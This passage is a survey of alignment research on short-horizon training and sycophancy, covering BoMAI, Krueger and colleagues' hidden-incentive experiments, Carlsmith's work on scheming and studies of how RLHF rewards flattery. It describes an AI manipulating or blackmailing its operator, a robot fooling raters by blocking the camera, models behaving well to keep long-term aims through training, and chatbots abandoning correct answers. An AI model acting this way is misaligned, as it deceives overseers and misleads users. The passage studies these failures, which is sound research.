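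Hubinger was most moved by Collman's objection about imitation, the use that was supposed to justify LCDT. Collman argued that to imitate people accurately, an LCDT agent may have to run something inside itself that counts as an agent. It would then ignore any effects its adjustments had through that component, and so misjudge how to improve its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought it might even be an advantage if people can be simulated without creating agents, but that doing so efficiently might be impossible. He and Shimi hoped that overseers could one day check whether a trained model follows a rule like LCDT, though this would require a stronger version that first solves the labeling problem.

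## Whether training rewards stay inside the episode, 2019 to 2023

The argument for per-episode reward assumes that training gives an action no credit for what happens after the episode ends. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers examined this assumption in a proof about an idealized agent and in experiments on very simple learners. The assumption can hold, but seemingly harmless details of the training can make it false.

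### An operator shut in with the agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a locked door to enforce the end of the episode. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If she presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

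BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until she leaves the room. By then BoMAI has received all its rewards for the episode, so a plan to gain power outside the room would not increase them.

Cohen and colleagues themselves found a gap in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory. An agent that learns from experience might conclude that its reward is the number in memory, not the number the operator typed. Both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number could gain by tricking the operator into starting, after she leaves, a process that changes that number.

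Their remedy is to make that belief improbable from the start. BoMAI considers a vast set of hypotheses about its environment and plans with the most probable one. Each hypothesis has ℓ cells of memory to compute what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell makes a hypothesis a hundred times less probable. A hypothesis in which rewards depend on events outside the room must track those events during the episode, which should take more cells than tracking the room alone.

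The main safety theorem concerns "benign" hypotheses, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on any effects that the agent's actions in that episode had on the outside world. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI plans only with benign hypotheses from some episode onward approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The theorem depends mostly on this last assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but they offered this only as a proof of concept.

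A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. No computer could run BoMAI, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offered only informal reassurance about the period before the agent settles on benign hypotheses.

The proof does not rule out manipulation of the operator inside the room. Cohen and colleagues wrote that BoMAI has an incentive to give her a convincing solution, and that correctness matters only as far as she can recognize it. It would also have a reason to talk her out of leaving early, since it gets 0 reward for the rest of the episode if she does. Cohen and colleagues didn't consider deception a dangerous failure here, because people could discover the fault later and correct it. A better-informed team could ask for a new proposal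 in one episode and the best argument against it in another.

They took more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. The agent would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They replied that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves. This works if she knows that the agent is threatening her, but if she believes in a bad plan, she will leave and carry it out, causing damage even if the agent doesn't want it.

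BoMAI has a short horizon because Cohen and colleagues wrote one into its decision rule. Engineers don't write a neural network's decision rule, so its horizon also depends on how training adjusts the network.

### A game against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a short horizon would still act to gain later rewards. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's own behavior changes the inputs it later receives. For example, a news recommender can improve its predictions by learning what its users like, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that human feedback has the same problem, because a system can improve its scores by altering people's preferences.

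They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. Their test for this is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did last time, and receives one of four rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

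Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so each step is in effect its own episode and the agent should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it is equivalent to accepting a worse rating today to have a more generous overseer tomorrow.

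### Why policy gradients learn to defect

The plain version of the test used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that changes the probability of an action according to the reward that followed it. The agent's policy was one adjustable number that determined p, its probability of defecting.

The agent defects with probability p, and the update then moves that number toward defection by (1 − p) times the reward. It cooperates with probability 1 − p, and the update moves the number toward cooperation by p times the reward. Write r_D and r_C for the rewards of defecting and cooperating on this step. Leaving aside the learning rate, the average movement toward defection is

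p(1 − p)r_D − (1 − p)p r_C = p(1 − p)(r_D − r_C)

Having cooperated last time adds 1 to both r_D and r_C, so r_D − r_C is 1/2 in both rows of the table. The average movement is therefore p(1 − p)/2, which is positive whatever the agent did before.

Carlsmith discussed a similar case in *Scheming AIs*, in which an agent can take 1 point for itself today or give 10 points to tomorrow's agent. He understood that policy gradients would teach the agent to take the 1 point, but he wondered whether receiving the 10 points, which makes the day go better than the agent expected, might strengthen the policy that gave them. It would not, at least in Krueger and colleagues' test, because a good start raises the reward of whichever action the agent takes, so its effects on the two actions cancel on average.

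The results agreed with this, since learners trained by the plain method almost never acted on the incentive to cooperate. The same was true in a second test, where a learner predicted two numbers and could make one easier to predict next time by deliberately guessing the other badly.

### How Q-learning can come to cooperate

A Q-learning agent estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In this experiment, each estimate was the average of the immediate rewards that had followed that action, excluding any later rewards. The agent explored at random a tenth of the time.

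If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimate for defecting would be 0 (the average of −1/2 and 1/2) and the estimate for cooperating would be −1/2 (the average of −1 and 0), so the agent would defect. But a Q-learning agent tends to repeat its actions. While it is mostly defecting, most defections follow another defection and earn −1/2, and while it is mostly cooperating, most cooperative actions follow another one and earn 0. The averages then give too much weight to these repeated actions, and the two estimates can end up close together.

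This can keep cooperation going. An occasional random defection earns 1/2 and may push the estimate for defecting above the estimate for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting, receives a series of −1/2 rewards, and switches back when the estimate for defecting falls below the one for cooperating. The estimate for cooperating never includes its benefit on the next step. Both estimates average over rewards that depend on the agent's earlier actions, so they reflect a correlation rather than the value of each action.

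In 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07, and in the rest it learned to defect. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. To get cooperation, however, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of having defected for a reward of −1/2 and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without an initialization of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment is good evidence that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, but it does little to show that such failures are common.

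### Selection in an outer loop

Population-based training produced cooperation more readily. This method trains many learners in parallel and, after every few steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary updates are the inner loop, and the repeated selection among learners is the outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues kept the discount factor γ at 0 in the inner loop and ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They ranked the learners by their reward on the last step before each selection. That reward depended partly on the previous step, so learners that had been cooperating had an advantage of 1. The inner loop pushed every learner toward defection, but the outer loop copied those that still cooperated. With large populations and frequent selection, learners often failed the test by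 cooperating.

This happened even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues explained it with a population of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces one of them with a copy of the defector. On the next step, the copy also earns 1/2, because it has taken over a place where the last action was cooperation, while the original defector gets −1/2. If the example continues for one more step, both defectors get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0, and selection starts to replace the defectors.

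So the outer loop can produce cooperation either by rewarding results over a longer period or by exploiting the fact that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first mechanism predicts. The Q-learning experiment had isolated the second mechanism.

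This could affect an overseer. Suppose a company trains many versions of an adviser on one-session ratings, then keeps the version rated highest in the third session. Of the two invented advisers, the flatterer scores 0.8 in that session and the dependence-builder 0.95. One-session training works against the dependence-builder, so it may not produce one, but if it does, the company keeps it. A company that chooses between chatbot versions by how often users return is also running an outer loop.

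The strength of this selection in practice is uncertain. *Non-myopia stories* treats engineers' ordinary tuning of a training set-up as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to matter. Carlsmith thought that informal selection, such as researchers trying several algorithms and keeping the best, was generally weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming models. But a habit that creates dependence seems easier to select for than scheming, because versions of a chatbot can have the habit to different degrees.

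### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating no longer improves the learner's own standing, and makes it relatively worse by helping a rival.

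Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of the plain learners in both tests and eliminated majority cooperation in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It failed in a more realistic experiment, in which Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click and used its predictions to choose the top article. Each time a user saw an article at the top, that type of user became more interested in that type of article. Users also came back more often if the top article interested them. The network could therefore become more accurate by changing people's interests or by driving away users whose clicks were hard to predict.

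They compared 20 trials with population-based training, in which an outer loop selected for accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each trial had 20 recommenders. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. At accuracy levels above 60%, recommenders had changed their users more in the trials with selection than in those without it, while at lower levels they had changed them less.

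The simulation's rules made these users change, so the experiment is no evidence about how easily real readers change. It does show that selection made the recommender exploit such change. The result held across various settings as long as the types of users started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes, and without population-based training it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues thought the method unsuitable here because the copies of the audience diverge, so a recommender that suits one may not suit another. Human overseers also differ and change, so it is doubtful that rotating a model between them would work as well as it did in the prisoner's dilemma.

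### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith later distinguished the "incentivized episode", the period over which training does reward consequences, from the "intuitive episode", the natural-seeming unit that engineers choose to call an episode. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the intuitive episode was always one step. The incentivized episode was also one step under plain policy gradients, but population-based training lengthened it without changing the rewards or γ.

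The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run, because no update can respond to what happens after training ends. If training lasts from January 1 to July 1, the episode can be at most six months. It may be much shorter, but Carlsmith thought engineers would have to examine the training process, and preferably run experiments, to find out. He gave the example of a language model learning to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As he understood it, training also rewards the model for computation at one token that helps it predict later ones, so it would be an easy mistake to treat each prediction as a separate episode.

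A commenter objected that the concept of an "incentivized episode" was confused. By definition, only events inside the episode can cause an update, but those updates could still encourage a model to care about events outside it. Suppose developers could read a model's aims from its internal workings and rewarded any sign that it cared about the distant future. Every reward would arrive within the episode, yet training would directly encourage an aim that extends beyond it. The commenter suggested the term "incentivizing episode" because the definition specifies only which events do the incentivizing.

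Carlsmith had already allowed for part of this. He described a company that wants long-term profit and immediately rewards its model for decisions that seem likely to produce it. If the company judges well, the highest-scoring model may be one that pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith agreed that it would be natural to say training pressures the model toward that aim, but he still called the aim "beyond-episode" because the profit arrives too late to affect any update. Ngo's argument that accurate approval can teach long-range planning concerns the same kind of case.

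The commenter seems right that a definition can't settle which aims training encourages. But a narrower claim still holds, and it matters most for influence over an overseer. If nothing that happens after the episode can affect an update, training can't reinforce a particular manipulation for succeeding later. Training may still favor a model that would attempt such a manipulation.

### Myopic training and myopic aims

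*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents with short time horizons, distinguishes myopic training, a way of giving rewards, from myopic cognition, in which the agent itself cares only about the present episode. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition, but the essay argues that this isn't guaranteed. It also acknowledges that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition.

The essay's main example is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode would presumably press it. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, which the essay compares to deception during training.

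Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might not press the button. It could reason that the agent in the previous episode was very similar and probably made the same choice, and so treat its own restraint as a sign that its predecessor didn't press either. If all of them press, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none of them do, each gets 0. In a variation, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know what step it is on, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain.

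Training would tend to discourage this reasoning wherever it led to lower scores. Under policy gradients, pressing the button earns 1 point more than refraining, whatever happened in the previous episode, so the calculation for the prisoner's dilemma applies here too. *Non-myopia stories* makes the same point about bargains between similar agents, but notes that gradient descent cannot correct a model once training is over. Training on other tasks also might not determine what a model does when it first encounters such a button.

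Whether an agent presses a button does not reveal its aims either. It could care only about the present episode and simply want to leave buttons alone. The essay describes such odd aims as unlikely to matter in practice, but they show that a short horizon does not guarantee a harmless aim.

### Aims that outlast the episode

Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can't show what aims a more capable model would form, because a policy that consists of one number has no aims in any useful sense. Carlsmith, arguing mostly from theory, described two ways a more capable model might develop aims that extend beyond the incentivized episode.

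In the more common account, an aim that extends beyond the training episode arises by itself, because aims don't normally have time limits, and training fails to remove it. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem may still have the aim of getting the problem solved after the time is up. Making it indifferent to everything after that would take extra work that engineers may not know how to do.

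A model may also measure time in its own units. Training might teach it to finish within a certain number of words or clicks, but a user could take a second or a week to answer between them. Because an episode is measured in calendar time, Carlsmith thought an aim learned in other units was more likely to extend past it. He also considered models that start with a tangle of habits and later work out what they "really want", as some people do when they take up philosophy, but he doubted that the comparison with people was a good guide.

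However, training does punish a long-term aim that interferes with the current task. Carlsmith imagined the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but the model would score badly, so training would discourage the behavior. Training is least likely to correct a long-term aim when it leads to the same behavior as a short-term one.

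In the second route, the reward for the current episode itself favors a longer horizon. *Non-myopia stories*, which credits the argument to Hubinger, gives the example of an AI that engineers reward each day for collecting stamps. It has come to want only blue ones, so it passes up the others and scores poorly. If it began to care about getting blue stamps on all future days too, it would have a reason to collect every color for now, so that training would not change its aim and it could pursue blue stamps later. Its daily score would rise, so training could reinforce the longer horizon even though every reward arrived within the day.

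Carlsmith doubted that training could easily find this route. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which normally has to improve the score, and a slightly longer horizon might not be long enough to make the strategy worthwhile. He compared the problem to making small changes to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in order to make him devoted to the far future. But he didn't rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve, as they once did about the evolution of the eye.

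A model that behaves well to keep its long-term aim, or to gain trust it can use later, may earn the same ratings from an overseer as an honest model would. A short horizon doesn't expose the model, because it gives up no reward in the current episode.

Carlsmith was more hopeful about catching aims that extend beyond the episode if developers test for them early, before a model understands that it is in training. Developers could offer a coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it not to accept. An agent that cares only about the current episode would refuse. Once a model understands its situation, however, it may refuse because it wants coins over the long term and expects developers to correct it if it accepts.

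## Sycophancy under single-response ratings, from 2017 on

An early example of manipulation aimed at the current rating comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human feedback to deep neural networks. The paper applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games, with people choosing the better of two short video clips.

### A robot hand in front of the camera

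The example appears in OpenAI's blog post about this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A robot tasked with grasping objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. People who saw the scene through that camera couldn't easily judge depth, and they rated the trick as success.

The raters had little time to notice anything. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Their instructions told them to consider only what they saw in the clip. The training horizon was longer than the clip. The robotics tasks used a discount factor (γ) of 0.995, so a reward 60 steps later still counted for 74% of its value, and the robot could get credit for moving its hand into position. But once the hand was there, the misleading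 pose scored well at every moment, so training would have rewarded the robot for keeping it there even with γ at 0.

Christiano and colleagues also found a similar-looking fault with a different cause. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. A program playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. New comparisons can correct this because a person watching the rallies sees what is wrong. They would not have helped with the robot hand, because the people making them had misjudged what the hand was doing. OpenAI solved the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

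### Tests of agreement with the user

A chatbot can get a similar advantage from the user's own words, which often reveal what the user believes or hopes to hear. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in which a user introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view.

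Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether the same thing happened in ordinary written answers from commercial chatbots, and whether human ratings caused it. They tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

In one test, assistants commented on a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem. The user then gave them the same text with a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the comments had become more positive. The assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it or had written it, and criticized it more when the user said they disliked it.

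In another test, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even after saying they were highly confident. GPT-4, for example, correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologized and changed its answer to India.

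Accuracy also fell when the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure. The drop was as large as 27% for Llama 2, while GPT-4 was the most robust. The last test used 300 prompts in which the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the real poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake when analyzing the poem.

These tests establish how the assistants treated users. They don't establish that the behavior pays, because the users in the tests weren't giving ratings.

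### What raters and reward models preferred

To find out what human raters prefer, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

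Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong. No single feature changed the estimated probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. To get a persuasive sycophantic answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2 to compare that answer with two kinds of truthful answer.

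That reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the bare correction gave no reasons and a reward model may score a fuller answer higher whatever its content. When the truthful answer explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic one. But for the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

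Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a truthful explanation. They tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The workers had not written the prompts and were not playing the mistaken user, so those who chose the sycophantic answer had probably found it convincing rather than flattering. Researchers found a similar failure in 2024, when RLHF taught models to mislead raters about whether the models' answers were correct.

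A rating can reward a sycophantic answer, but training on ratings doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and the copying of users' mistakes both increased. But when Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers from an earlier model and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best, the copying of mistakes decreased, as did the tendency to adopt a suggested answer. In a harsher test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select from 4,096 of its answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truthfulness would have had only sycophantic answers to choose from about 25% of the time. For about half of these misconceptions, the reward model therefore selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful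 one was available.

### How training multiplies a small advantage

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such training increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a single prompt in which the user states something false. Before RLHF, the model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and the reward model scores that answer r(y). The number β sets how much the score counts relative to RLHF's penalty for drifting away from π₀. The best compromise is

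π(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Later scores appear nowhere in the formula, so it describes a horizon of one response.

Now let g(y) be 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under π₀ is the share of sycophantic answers before training. The share afterwards is the average of g exp(βr) under π₀, divided by Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(βr). Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the first theorem:

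change in share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Here Cov is the covariance under π₀. It is positive if sycophantic answers tend to have larger factors than honest ones. The theorem holds for every β above 0, provided training reaches the ideal compromise.

Suppose 30% of the answers are sycophantic at the start and each scores 0.5 higher than every honest answer. If β is 2, training multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the share rises from 30% to about 54%. The table also shows results for other values of β and for sycophantic answers that score 0.5 lower.

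| β | Sycophantic answers score 0.5 higher | Sycophantic answers score 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

The starting share of sycophantic answers also matters. With the same advantage and a β of 2, a model that starts at 1% ends at only 2.7%, and one that starts at zero stays there. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when a model is sure of its own answer regardless of what the user believes.

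The 54% depends on all sycophantic answers having one score and all honest answers having another. When scores vary within a group, the average can mislead. Suppose honest answers all score 0, nine tenths of the sycophantic answers score −0.5, and the remaining tenth are unusually persuasive and score 1.5. Sycophantic answers then average −0.3, so the reward seems to favor honesty. With a β of 0.5, the sycophantic share falls from 30% to 28%, but with a β of 2 it rises to 50%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few persuasive answers.

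For this reason, the second theorem covers only weak optimization. If sycophancy has a positive covariance with the reward, then sycophancy increases for every β up to some limit, but the theorem doesn't specify that limit. Under stronger optimization, whether sycophancy increases depends on its covariance with exp(βr), which can have the opposite sign.

A third theorem covers best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests. The choice depends only on how the answers rank, so if every sycophantic answer scores even slightly higher than every honest one, the chosen answer is honest only when all N candidates are. If 30% of the model's answers are sycophantic, the chosen answer is sycophantic 51% of the time with two candidates and 76% with four.

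### From biased choices to a biased reward

Most reward models assume that the probability of a rater choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. In the common Bradley–Terry version, this difference equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the first answer to the probability of choosing the second. The sycophantic answer's reward advantage of 0.5 in the worked case therefore corresponds to raters choosing it 62% of the time.

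Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias on a prompt by pairing every agreeing answer with every correcting answer and averaging the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Their fourth theorem states that if raters' choices fit the kind of model used to learn the reward, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this bias is positive.

The learned reward can favor correction even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the agreeing answer is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

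Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the fifth theorem allows for this. If the reward model's predicted probabilities on these mixed pairs have an average error of ε, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then agreement has an average reward advantage of at least the raters' bias minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). For example, with a bias of 0.5, an error of 0.02 and a δ of 0.1, the advantage is at least about 0.28.

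Both results concern an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity, so Shapira and colleagues also tested actual reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. Such differences between prompts could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

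The same figures show that these reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. Rating single responses therefore rewards sycophancy over correction only on a minority of prompts, though a substantial one.

Raters could have this bias because they like an answer that seems kind to the user, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the mistaken belief and choose the answer that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models.

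A University of Michigan experiment gives some reason to think that users might give chatbots lower ratings for disagreeing with them. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 US adults chose what to do in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and then read an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning. Supportive responses made participants more confident. Challenging responses did not significantly reduce their confidence, but made them less interested in using AI for similar conversations. However, the participants weren't rating answers for training, and the dilemmas had no correct solution.

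### Whether models are sycophantic before RLHF

Ratings may not be the source of sycophancy if models agree with users before anyone rates them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez and colleagues' finding that large base models, which have only been pretrained to predict text, already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Later studies disagreed. For instance, a rerun of one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, while another group found that small base models gave up their answers about half the time under a plain challenge.

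Yao and colleagues thought that part of the disagreement came from counting how often a model changes its answer. This rate depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how sure the model was to begin with, so they measured the two separately. A model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gives its own answer to the probability it gives the answer the user suggests. The push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead.

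In an invented example, a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's suggested answer 20%, so its lead, the natural log of the ratio between them, is 1.10. After the user's claim, the probabilities are 40% and 45%, and the lead is −0.12. The claim has lowered the lead by 1.22, and the model changes its answer. A second model starts at 90% and 5%, a lead of 2.89. The same shift leaves it with a lead of 1.67, so it keeps its answer and seems more independent, although the claim influenced it just as much.

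Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 versions of open models from five families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They put a claim about the answer before the question and varied who made it, from a professor in the subject to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". In other tests, they objected to the model's answer.

Every base model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to claims from more credible sources. Further training changed the size of this effect but not how the models ranked the sources. By contrast, base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, while every model with further training changed its answer more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. When the objection named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up answers they had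 been more certain of about as often as those they had been less certain of.

The first kind of deference is partly reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer. The second is harder to defend, because a model that responds to evidence should need more of it to change a high-confidence answer than a low-confidence one.

Even so, ratings can't be the only cause of the second kind. Two of the families included versions trained on example answers but not yet on people's preferences, and these versions gave way more than their base models. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. They argued that training would have removed it if the reward model had strongly discouraged it, but it persisted.

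The objection is therefore right that a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't by itself prove that its ratings rewarded sycophancy. It doesn't refute the claim that ratings reward sycophancy, because the evidence for that claim comes directly from raters and reward models. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training can only multiply answers that the model already gives sometimes, so the theory requires some earlier sycophancy. If a model learned sycophancy from text or examples, shortening the horizon of its later rewards would not remove it.

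Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10–80% of items after an objection, depending on the model and the wording. Their own models were small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their results may not carry over to the most capable chatbots.

### Agreement without intent

Another objection is that even if all of this is true, it does not amount to manipulation. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that a sycophant is traditionally someone who flatters insincerely for personal gain, which assumes a human motive. A model that agrees because agreement scored well may have no such motive. They also criticize researchers for labeling behavior sycophantic without measuring how people perceive it.

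Reading a model's answers is unlikely to settle whether it is planning to flatter. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations that involved social pressure. A program that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the researchers could separate the modes perfectly using the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onward. So answers that look alike can come from different processes, though a difference in process isn't evidence of a plan.

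In practice, a model can also flatter a user without agreeing with false claims. In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist gave ChatGPT false objections about climate change. ChatGPT often called them fair or partly right, and it apologized for being "too defensive" when the journalist threatened to leave, but it stayed with the scientific consensus on the facts. This is one person's trial, and the same article mentions a report by UNESCO and University College London that found many models quickly abandoned climate facts under pressure.

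The objection has some merit as a point about wording, but the argument for short horizons is about incentives, which don't require intent. The influence can also be covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense. A user who receives praise for an essay normally can't see the harsher comments the same chatbot would have given if they had said they disliked the essay.

### Reducing sycophancy

A developer who has already limited reward to a single response has to reduce sycophancy in some other way, by changing the ratings, the reward calculated from them or the finished model.

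Researchers have had some success with the last of these. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study from the EMNLP conference in October 2026, in which four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement. By acting on these representations, they could strengthen or weaken each behavior without much effect on the other two. A cruder method might make a model contradict users who are right. The same month, *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026) reported that researchers had curbed sycophancy with another method, which Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti describe in *ACM AI Letters*. Curbing sycophancy in a finished model doesn't change what raters reward, though, so further training on the same ratings could bring it back.

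Sharma and colleagues changed the reward by adding an exchange to each conversation shown to the reward model, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Answers chosen with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen with the ordinary one. The modified version still did much worse than a perfect judge on the misconceptions.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the sycophantic answers and m₀ the average over the honest ones. The penalty is

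λ = (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀)

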